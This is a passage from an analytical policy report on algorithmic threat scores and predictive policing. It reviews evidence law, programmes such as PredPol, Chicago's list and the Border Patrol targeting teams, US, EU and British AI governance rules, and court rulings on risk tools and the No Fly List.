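The polygraph partly supports this explanation. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an early lie detector test because scientists had not generally accepted it. Most US courts have excluded polygraph results ever since, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, although some admit them if both sides agree in advance. Police and security agencies kept using the polygraph where judges had no say.

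Using a forensic instrument in court does not guarantee scrutiny. Judges admitted fingerprints for about a century before the first large black-box study, and the best review of the polygraph came from Congress's concern about screening, where no jury would see the result. Threat scores also reach judges, for example through the pretrial tools that courts use at bail hearings. But the federal rules of evidence don't apply at those hearings or when a judge decides whether to issue a search warrant, so a judge may see a score without anyone having to show that it is reliable.

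Lawsuits filed after a tool has been used can also reveal how it works. Litigation brought out ICE's scoring rules and much of what the public knows about how officers use ELITE. In both cases, someone had a reason to challenge the agency and a judge could demand answers. A trial can provide both conditions, but people who never learn they were flagged can't bring a case of any kind.

Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine output in US federal courts to the same standard as expert testimony, so a trial could test whether the output is reliable. That standard comes from Rule 702, which requires reliable methods and enough data. In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, described a possible gap in Rule 702. A witness who only operated a facial recognition system might report its result without knowing how the system works,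 and Rule 702 does not clearly apply to that testimony.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many critics thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, for instance, feared the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

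In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward yet. It prepared a narrower draft that covers only AI and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also drafted guidance for judges, who would consider:

- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
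- whether its training data represent the people it is being used on
- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated it
- whether the other side has had access to it
- whether anyone can reproduce or audit the result.

This is a good list for any threat score, whether or not it is used in court. The Bristol exploitation models would have failed the last item because nobody could find their code.

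The rule may never take effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned to hear from experts at a symposium in October 2026, and one question was whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

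Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a different solution from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. He notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He would treat an AI's statement as hearsay, the category that generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. The committee thinks the hearsay rule fits poorly because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin replies that the existing hearsay framework is well suited to separating AI evidence courts should admit from evidence they should exclude.

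Neither proposal would have much effect on a flag that only sends officers to a home. Draft Rule 707 covers only evidence presented at trial. Hearsay rules generally restrict statements offered to prove what they assert, so an officer might still mention a flag to explain why the police went to the home. Neither change would help someone whom police search and release.

The table compares the instruments as they stand. "Threat scores" covers the police, border and pretrial tools described earlier.

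| Instrument | Is the truth known in tests? | Are error rates published? | Are tests independent? | Can the person challenge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | In laboratories, but often not in the field | For specific incidents, but not reliably for screening | Partly; agencies with polygraph programmes funded 21 of 57 studies | In court, where most US judges exclude it anyway |
| Fingerprints | Yes, because organisers choose the prints | Yes | Partly; the FBI helped to run the main study | Yes, at trial |
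| DNA software | Yes, because laboratories mix known samples | Yes, mainly for simpler mixtures | Partly; developers ran many of the studies | Yes, but courts disagree about access to source code |
| Terrorism checklists | Rarely, because few people reoffend | Mostly for agreement between assessors | Rarely | Sometimes, by questioning the assessor |
| Threat scores | Partly, through arrests and other recorded outcomes | For some pretrial tools, but few police or border tools | For some pretrial tools, but rarely for others | Seldom, because most people never learn of the score |

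## How do they compare with earlier predictive policing?

In the early 2010s, police forces in the United States and Britain began using software to forecast where crime would happen and who would be involved. Researchers, auditors and reporters have examined many of these programmes, and the seven described here have all ended. The tests of the programmes had serious faults, but outsiders could read them, which they can't do for most border and intelligence tools.

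A place-based forecast marks the small areas where crime is most likely during the next shift, so that officers can patrol them. A person-based list ranks people by how likely they are to commit a crime or become a victim of one. Errors about places mostly waste patrol time, although residents may face more stops, while an error on a list can bring police to the same person's door repeatedly.

### PredPol in Los Angeles and Kent

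PredPol, a Californian company, based its forecasts on a model of earthquakes. One burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. The software divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates a daily crime rate for each:

rate = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate comes from the past year's crimes in that box. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose both are 0.1 and a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day. A burglary today adds 0.01, which doubles the rate, and about half the increase is gone after a week. Each day the software ranks the boxes and puts the top 20 on a map for officers.

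*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared these maps with maps that police analysts drew. The seven authors disclosed that two of them had founded PredPol and three others sat on its advisory board. They first measured accuracy in silent trials, in which officers did not have the map being tested.

| Area | Share of land in the boxes | Crimes caught by the software | Crimes caught by the analyst |
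|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The last two columns are sensitivities, the share of recorded crimes that fell inside a box. In Southwest Los Angeles, the software's boxes had about 3.5 times as much crime as would be expected from their share of the land. That figure is close to a likelihood ratio, and it falls within the range of 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for pretrial tools. In Maidstone, the software's figure was 85 and the analyst's was 60, but both are high partly because much of the district is countryside with little to steal. The software's lead over the analyst, a factor of 1.4, is a better measure of its skill.

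Much of the software's lead in Los Angeles may have come from marking the same places day after day. On average, 97% of its boxes stayed in place from one day to the next, and 62% were still there a month later. The Southwest analyst kept only 27% overnight, moving the rest to wherever crimes had just happened. A simple count of the past year's crimes would also mark the same places for weeks, but the trial compared the software only with counts of the past three and seven days.

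The researchers then tested whether the maps reduced crime. On each of 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, officers received one of two kinds of map at random, without knowing that there were two kinds. The main result was that patrols using the software's maps cut crime by 7.4%.

This figure estimates the difference between patrolling the software's boxes and not patrolling them at all. CrimeSolutions, a website on which the US Department of Justice summarises research, wrongly presents it as the reduction compared with patrols that used the analysts' maps. Mohler and colleagues calculated it by comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. For every 1,000 minutes of patrol, they found about one fewer crime on software days and about half a crime fewer on analyst days. Only the software result was statistically significant, but judging by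 the paper's margins of error, the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance.

The random draw also did not determine how long officers spent in the boxes. They went there when they had spare time, and they have more of it on quiet days, so heavy patrols would coincide with low crime even if the patrols had no effect. Comparing the number of crimes per day under each map avoids this problem. The paper's counts work out to 5.6 crimes a day in Foothill with either map, and in North Hollywood to 8.7 with the software's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. (The counts for Southwest leave out some shifts.) The trial is therefore good evidence that the software picked better boxes than the analysts did, but weak evidence that this reduced crime.

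### Plainfield's unused predictions

The Markup, a US news site that investigates technology, made a simpler check in 2023. Its reporters compared police reports with 23,631 predictions that the company, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a PPV below 0.5%. City officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols, so Plainfield had unintentionally run a silent trial.

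This seems to contradict the Los Angeles trial because the two used different measures. Mohler and colleagues reported the share of crimes that fell in a box, while The Markup reported the share of predictions that came true. In the Southwest test, the software marked about 4,680 boxes on the days counted, and 46 crimes fell inside them, so only about 1% of those predictions came true as well. Each Plainfield prediction also named a type of crime, which made it harder to get right.

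Both PPVs are low because very few blocks have a burglary on any one shift, so an officer sent to a marked box can expect nothing to happen. A PPV alone isn't enough for a police chief to choose between methods, because it doesn't show whether an analyst, or a map of last year's burglaries, would have picked better boxes in Plainfield.

### Shreveport's field experiment

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated a field experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, where the police had built their own model. The model estimated the chance of at least one property crime during the next month in each block-sized square. Squares with a chance of 40% to 60% were orange on the map, and those with a higher chance were red. From June to December 2012, three districts chosen at random sent extra patrols to the coloured squares. Three similar districts sent theirs to places where crimes had recently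 clustered.

RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. The forecasts may still have reduced crime, because a trial with six districts can miss all but a very large effect. The police also departed from the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to keep tactics the same across districts, and the hours officers spent on the project fell by more than 60%.

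Two of the three forecast districts, which shared a commander, had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts for the first four months. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when patrol hours fell. Each of these two districts had used about 70% more officer hours than the third, and their patrol cars did not have to answer routine calls. The extra policing may therefore have mattered more than the map, although results from one command can't settle the question.

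The predicted hot spots hardly moved from month to month, and RAND doubted that police needed a forecast when they already had maps of past crimes. The researchers recommended testing in future trials how much the two kinds of map differ in where officers would be sent, according to NIJ, the Justice Department research institute that funded the experiment.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The first version of Chicago's list, in 2013, named 426 people whom an algorithm rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The algorithm relied heavily on whether police had arrested them alongside people who were later murdered. District commanders were supposed to intervene before anyone was shot, but got little guidance on how.

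In 2016 the RAND researchers who had evaluated Shreveport compared people on the list with similar people who were not. People on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, so the programme had not noticeably protected them, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to look for suspects in unsolved cases.

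If they were right, the list helped produce arrests that would later seem to confirm it. Suppose 20 people on a list and 20 similar people off it each commit a shooting. If detectives start with the list and solve 10 of the shootings by people on it but only 5 of the others, arrest records will make the people on the list look twice as dangerous as those off it. Burglary forecasts are less exposed to this problem, because victims report most of the burglaries that police record, whether or not an officer was watching the block.

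The Chicago police replied that they had since improved the model, but the study could not test the newer version. They had also greatly expanded it, and in 2017 the city published scores, without names, for nearly 400,000 people. In January 2020 the city's inspector general raised concerns about the later version too, including unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and consequences for people whose arrests had never led to a conviction.

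### LASER's points

Los Angeles police ran a points list called LASER alongside PredPol. A person got 5 points each for gang membership, an arrest with a handgun, a violent crime on their record, and being on probation or parole. They also got 1 point for each recent police contact that officers had written up. Analysts put the highest scorers on bulletins for patrol officers.

Because police contacts added points, a high score could lead to stops that raised it further. Suppose a man on probation whom police have labelled a gang member has 10 points, and officers who have seen his bulletin stop him five times in a year. He now has 15 points without having done anything new, the same score as if he had also committed a violent crime.

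The inspector general of the city's Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the force, reviewed both programmes in 2019, eight years after they began. Of the people LASER had labelled chronic offenders, 44% had been arrested for a violent crime once or never, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. Police stations had also chosen people inconsistently. The data were too poor for the inspector general to tell whether either LASER or PredPol had reduced crime.

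### Pasco County, Durham and London

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave residents points for arrests and for being a suspect, and repeatedly sent deputies to visit the highest scorers and their families. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that deputies had targeted almost 1,000 people in five years, at least a tenth of them under 18.

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, used a machine-learning tool called HART to help decide which people under arrest could join a scheme offering support instead of prosecution. Its developers published their method. They trained the tool on about 104,000 custody records and tested it on later ones, where it put about 63% of people in the correct one of three risk groups.

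London's Metropolitan Police kept a database called the Gangs Matrix, which rated suspected gang members red, amber or green by the harm they might do. It listed about 3,800 people in 2017, of whom 78% were black, according to Amnesty International. The Information Commissioner's Office found in 2018 that the force did not clearly distinguish victims of gangs from offenders and had shared the data too widely.

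### Who exposed the weaknesses?

| Programme | Who exposed the weaknesses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PredPol | The Los Angeles inspector general and The Markup | Kent dropped it in 2018 and Los Angeles in 2020; the company closed at the end of 2023 |
| Shreveport | RAND | The experiment ended in December 2012 |
| Strategic Subject List | RAND and Chicago's inspector general | Police retired it in November 2019 |
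| LASER | Campaigners who sued for records, then the inspector general | Police suspended the list in 2018 and ended the programme in 2019 |
| Pasco County | The Tampa Bay Times and four residents who sued | In 2024 the sheriff's office admitted violating their constitutional rights and paid $105,000; it had already stopped the programme |
| HART | Academics and the campaign group Big Brother Watch | Police stopped using it in 2020 |
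| Gangs Matrix | Amnesty, the Information Commissioner's Office and claimants backed by Liberty | Police agreed in 2022 to remove more than 1,000 people and closed it in 2024 |

Evidence of inaccuracy seldom ended a programme by itself. Chicago kept its list for three years after RAND's study. Los Angeles police said they were dropping PredPol because of the pandemic's effect on their budget, and Durham police said they dropped HART because of the work needed to keep it up to date. But critics would have had a much weaker case without the evidence, which they could get because of how local policing works.

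Researchers could test earlier predictive policing systems against recorded crimes, and anyone with a city's burglary reports can check a burglary forecast. Intelligence services seldom have comparable records. The NSA, for example, had only seven known couriers to test SKYNET on.

Public funding also produced records of earlier predictive policing. NIJ's grant for Shreveport paid for both the experiment and an evaluation, and reporters could ask cities for contracts, scores and emails, as they later did with Avon and Somerset's models. Many intelligence contracts are classified, so reporters may not know they exist.

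Local politicians could act on what became public about earlier predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, banned predictive policing by a city council vote in 2020, and campaigners in Los Angeles could confront the Police Commission at public meetings. The committees that oversee intelligence services do much of their work in private. They can see secrets that a city council can't, which should make them better at checking a tool, but the public can't tell whether they have checked it.

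Finally, under the earlier programs, some people knew or suspected that police had listed them. Pasco's deputies visited listed people at home, sometimes at night. In London, the musician Awate Suleiman joined the case against the Gangs Matrix after the police refused to tell him whether he was on it. By contrast, a traveller who gets extra questions at an airport may never suspect that a score prompted them. Suspicion alone may not be enough for a lawsuit. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages.

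### The Border Patrol's targeting teams

A federal programme that became public in September 2026 lacks most of these conditions, although it ends in an ordinary traffic stop. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse people's financial activity and other data, then prompt local police to stop drivers who are not suspected of any specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports teams in the Spokane and Laredo sectors. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency, would not tell Gizmodo whether the Border Patrol's other 18 sectors have them.

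The public knows the details of one case. In May 2026 a Border Patrol analyst looked at the finances and criminal record of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana, and contacted the state's highway patrol. A sergeant stopped Olson and gave an obstructed number plate as the reason. The sergeant also wrote that the analyst had told him of "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking". Officers charged Olson with driving under the influence, and prosecutors later added possession of marijuana with intent to distribute. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the marijuana came from his job at a licensed farm in California.

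Nobody outside the agency knows whether software scored Olson. *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (Cushing, 2026) describes an algorithm that searches bank records in bulk, but the document it quotes says only that the analyst reviewed databases. The evidence for automation is stronger in a related Border Patrol programme. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (PBS, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes an algorithm that flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route.

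CBP has published no test of the teams' tips, so they have less known validation than even Shreveport's predictions. Yet the tips would be easier to test than most threat scores, because officers who search a car learn within an hour or so whether it contains drugs. The tip about Olson concerned drug trafficking, so the driving charge should not count as a success. The marijuana might count, but wages from a legal cannabis farm could also look like a dealer's income. To test the tips, CBP would also have to compare their results with those of ordinary stops by the same officers.

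In an interview for WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the presenter suggested to 404 Media's Joseph Cox that the method had worked, since police caught somebody. Cox called this a fair criticism but pointed to a driver in Texas who had done nothing wrong, whom the Border Patrol had also singled out using its predictions. One success and one failure are not enough to estimate the PPV.

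The way Olson found out about the unit also makes the tips look more accurate than they may be. Cushing notes that Olson received the document about it during discovery, when prosecutors must hand over evidence to the defence. Suppose the teams prompt 100 stops and officers find drugs in 5 of them. Those 5 drivers may see a document like Olson's, while the other 95 leave believing they were stopped for a dirty number plate. A PPV of 5% would then look like 100% to the courts. Judges may not examine the tip even in the 5 cases, because *Whren v. United States* (1996) allows police to stop a driver for a genuine traffic violation whatever their real motive.

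CBP told 404 Media that the work complies with the law, privacy protections and oversight requirements, and that disclosing its methods could compromise investigations and endanger agents. Secrecy about the methods is partly justified, since smugglers who knew which payments attracted attention would avoid making them. But that risk doesn't justify withholding the number of tips or how many proved right. CBP also declined to say whether it gets warrants for the financial data, and EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, published on October 8, reports that CBP has refused to explain how it acquired the records.

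Members of Congress have asked about related programmes but so far have had little power to demand answers. Senator Markey's office published a letter to CBP about the number-plate algorithm and the pretexts that police use for stops. In November, 26 House Democrats wrote to 12 companies that supply DHS with technology, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies*. Their letter was not specifically about the targeting teams.

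Local oversight could still cover the part of the operation that local police carry out. The Montana Highway Patrol answers to the state, and its officers know when a Border Patrol call prompted a stop. If Montana's legislature required them to log every such stop, including those where they found nothing, it could measure how often the tips were right without seeing any federal data.

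## Who must check a threat score, and who answers when it is wrong?

The agency that uses a threat score is best placed to check it, because it can usually see both the flags and what happened afterwards. But other people also affect the result, and each has information the others lack. The table shows the usual position in the United States and Britain, though liability varies by country and type of agency.

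| | What they know | What they can change | What they can be liable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the score works and how it did in early tests | The data, weights and code | Breach of its contract with the agency, and occasionally negligence |
| Purchasing agency | Whom the tool scores and what staff do with flags | The threshold, the permitted uses and whether to use the tool at all | Breaches of privacy, equality or human rights law, though US federal agencies are largely immune from damages |
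| Analyst | The records behind one flag | Whether to pass the flag on | Usually only internal discipline |
| Deciding officer | What is happening at the scene | Whether to stop, search or detain | Misconduct and, in the US, personal liability for violating clearly established rights |
| Overseer, such as a regulator or inspector | What the agency discloses or the law lets them demand | Future practice, through orders or recommendations | Very little |

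Suppose the invented police force from the first section warns its officers that the 23-year-old man may have a weapon. He is unarmed, and an officer injures him. The developer can point out that the force chose a threshold of 5, and that 7 would not have flagged him. The force can say that the score was only advisory, and the dispatcher can say that procedure required the warning.

In the United States, the officer may have the best defence. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts judge the use of force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done. A reasonable officer who expects a gun may use force sooner, so the false flag that contributed to the injury also helps the officer's defence.

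One way to close this gap is to require a senior official at the agency to approve the tool in writing after seeing its error rates for the planned use. That official would be accountable if nobody had measured those rates. Without such an official, even the head of an agency may not know what tools it uses, as when the West Midlands chief constable wrongly told MPs that his force did not use AI.

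### The American rules

US federal agencies already have a somewhat similar rule. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21, sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning tools whose output is a principal basis for serious decisions. The memo presumes that law-enforcement risk assessments of individuals and risk assessments used in immigration detention are high-impact.

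An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators and, "when appropriate", give people a human review and a chance to appeal. It had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the tool.

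The memo does not set a minimum accuracy or require agencies to publish their test results. As a result, the public can learn little about DHS's *Hurricane Score* from its inventory entry. From 2019, ICE used this software to rate how likely immigrants it was monitoring in the community were to abscond, on a scale of 1 to 5. DHS answered "yes" when asked about testing and impact assessment, but did not report in the entry how many people with a score of 5 absconded. The chief AI officer carried out the independent review, and according to the entry, the law, operational limits or government guidance rule out an appeal.

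*Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that the Hurricane Score also depended on how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. Stricter monitoring could therefore raise the score and lead to more monitoring, the same kind of loop as in LASER. An outside reviewer with the formula could have spotted this loop.

Appeals are also of little use to people who don't know that software scored them. The Biden administration's version of the memo required agencies to notify people whom AI negatively affected, but M-25-21 does not, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025).

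Agencies have several ways out of the duties that remain.

| Way out | Condition |
|---|---|
| The tool is not high-impact | An official explains in writing why its output is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Pilot | The trial is limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer finds that a requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and renews the finding each year |
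| Hand-written rules | People wrote all the rules the software follows |
| National security | The tool belongs to an intelligence agency or is part of a national security system |

DHS used the first for ELITE, the address-scoring tool, partly because officers review its output. That review doesn't settle whether ELITE is high-impact, since OMB says a tool can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the memo applies only to the parts of a system that rely on AI. DHS could therefore assess the language model that reads addresses from old records but not the map officers use to choose where to go.

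The pilot exemption can also apply to tools already in use. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that ICE had moved a number-plate tool back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. ICE gave no reason. Agencies with options like these have little need for waivers, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found almost none in use.

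The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) says that AI in criminal justice is mostly conventional statistics, such as regression. M-25-21 covers these methods, however simple, if the software learns from data. But it excludes hand-written rules, so it may not cover a points list whose weights officials chose themselves, such as ICE's Risk Classification Assessment. Its requirements would then miss tools that nobody ever fitted to outcomes, which most need testing.

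### What the American rules have changed

Some agencies acted on the deadline. FedScoop reported in April that the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any tool that did not meet the requirements, while Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact tools or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy instead reclassified two tools as not high-impact.

DHS and the Department of Justice, the agencies with the most power over people's liberty, did worse, and both missed the deadline. DHS posted its update in July, with most safeguard entries for its high-impact tools filled in and the Hurricane Score retired. The Justice Department had posted nothing by August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The FBI's January inventory showed that it had not completed the requirements for any of the nine high-impact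 tools it was using. FedScoop's reports mention no case in which OMB forced an agency to switch off a tool.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the minimal standards that apply to them. The department's own reports can make compliance look better than it is. DHS (2024) said in December that 24 of its 29 deployed tools affecting rights or safety already met the earlier version of the rules. According to Mackler, the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later found that DHS had not done enough to demonstrate compliance.

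The department's updated AI directive, in force since September 2026, now lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of future behaviour. The directive also forbids officials to rely solely on AI for an arrest or search, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A waiver must be documented and consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so it can't override M-25-21. But critics told FedScoop that waivers require no independent review and never expire.

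The waiver matters more for national security systems, because M-25-21 doesn't apply to them and the DHS directive does. OMB (2024) reports that when it was writing the earlier memo, commenters warned that agencies might use the exclusion to shield policing and immigration tools. Intelligence agencies follow a separate presidential memorandum from June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that this memorandum requires controllable systems and clear lines of accountability. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* says that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights, and that it replaced one whose companion framework had banned certain uses.

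### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble lists examples of the personal facts this covers, such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

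The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A force that scored a man only on his age, debts and postcode would break it. If a witness had already placed him at a burglary, software could help officers assess his involvement. Most of the police tools in this report use criminal records, so they would probably be classed as "high-risk" rather than banned.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, state how accurate it is and design it so that a person can oversee it. The police or border agency must assign competent staff to supervise it, keep its logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties would greatly improve on what most people flagged by software get now. But developers of most police tools certify their own compliance, and the EU lists police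 and border systems in a part of its register that the public can't see.

The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027. Under the Act as passed in 2024, public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The ban on profiling has applied since February 2025, and penalties have been possible since August 2025. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty for a banned crime prediction.

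Older EU law already limits decisions that software makes alone. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The case concerned ordinary data protection law, but the rules for police are worded similarly. If courts read them the same way, a police agency could not avoid those rules merely by having an officer approve the score.

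The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service's own tool can therefore fall outside the Act, but if police also use it to investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. Outsiders may struggle to find out who uses the tool.

### Britain

Britain has no general AI law, but police must follow data protection, equality and human rights law, and assess the privacy risks of a high-risk system before they use it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on decisions that police software makes without meaningful human involvement. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. In other cases, a force must normally tell the person about the decision and let them contest it, unless this would harm an investigation.

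The national transparency standard for algorithms is mandatory for central government departments but not for police forces. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that only two police records had appeared by 2025. It adds that national guidance tells forces to check for racial disparities but gives little detail on how, and that forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

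The data protection regulator has enforced the general law, but usually only after a system was in use. It ordered changes to London's Gangs Matrix in 2018, and in 2024 it issued an enforcement notice to the Home Office for failing to assess the privacy risks of tracking migrants by GPS. Neither case established how accurate a threat score must be.

### What courts have required

Courts have also avoided setting an accuracy standard. In the four disputes below, judges looked mainly at whether the agency had followed a fair process.

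In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man in Wisconsin challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk. He said he could not test the scores' accuracy because the maker of COMPAS kept its formula secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the facts that went into the scores and that the trial judge would have given him the same sentence without them.

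The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must include warnings that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups, not individuals, and that nobody had completed a validation study for Wisconsin. But the court still let judges use the score when considering whether someone can safely stay in the community, and that decision is hard to separate from deciding whether to imprison them.

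*Loomis* left open how accurate a tool must be and whether a defendant could ever see the formula. A defendant who checks the inputs can confirm that he has two convictions, but he can't learn whether the software gives them too much weight. The warnings are better than none, but they don't include the tool's positive predictive value, so the judge must guess how far to discount the score.

The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep the information it uses about prisoners accurate, and the court held that this covers the results of risk assessment tools as well as basic facts such as a prisoner's age. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, had argued that nobody had shown that five of these tools worked for Indigenous people. The service had known about this concern since 2000 and had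 done no research to settle it.

The court declared that the service had broken the law. It rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, awarded him no money and did not find that the tools were biased. To keep using the tools, the service had to investigate whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might have to stop using them if they did. The judges did not say how much research would be enough or set a deadline.

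Even so, *Ewert* is the most useful of these rulings for someone with a threat score, because the prisoner did not have to prove that the tool was wrong, only that the agency had good reason to doubt it and had not checked. The US Privacy Act imposes a similar duty of accuracy, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents, and law-enforcement agencies can exempt their records from it.

*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020) concerned live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal in London found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The force had also breached its equality duty, because it never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force couldn't see the training data because the manufacturer treated it as commercially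 confidential. The judges understood the manufacturer's position but said it did not relieve the force of its duty.

That reasoning applies to a purchased threat score. A police force that can't test a product, or have someone independent test it, should not buy it. The judges also refused to treat a human check of each match as a substitute for investigating bias. They did not find that the software was biased, or say what kind of test would be good enough or how large a difference would be unacceptable.

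Later events show why it is hard to decide who answers for a wrong score. Jorgensen and colleagues report that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned. At a threshold that avoided falsely identifying Black people, the system was more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than others on it. In April the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's revised policy, finding that the policy constrained officers enough.

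The American No Fly List cases are the closest court cases to a secret threat score, because the government bans people from flying based on a prediction that they may commit terrorism. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled for 13 people who could not board flights. The government would neither confirm that they were on the list nor explain why. The judge ordered the government to tell them whether they were on the list, give reasons as far as security allowed, and let them respond. Later that year, it told seven of them that they were not.

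Under a new procedure, the government tells US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the No Fly List and may give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld this procedure as applied to the plaintiffs still on the list, even though the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence. The plaintiffs' experts had argued that nobody had validated the government's predictions about who poses a threat, but the court did not require the government to show how often such predictions are right.

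An error can persist for years under this kind of secrecy. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was arrested at San Francisco airport in 2005. In 2014, after a trial, a judge found that an FBI agent had filled in a form the wrong way round. Ibrahim had to sue the government to find out about the mistake, which one phone call to the agent might have revealed.

The government can also try to end a case by taking the person off the list. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously let Yonas Fikre's case continue after his removal, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. The court did not decide whether his listing had been lawful. Damages are even harder to win. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), several Muslim men said the FBI had listed them for refusing to become informants. The Supreme Court ruled that they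 could sue the agents personally under a religious freedom law, but lower courts later found the agents immune.

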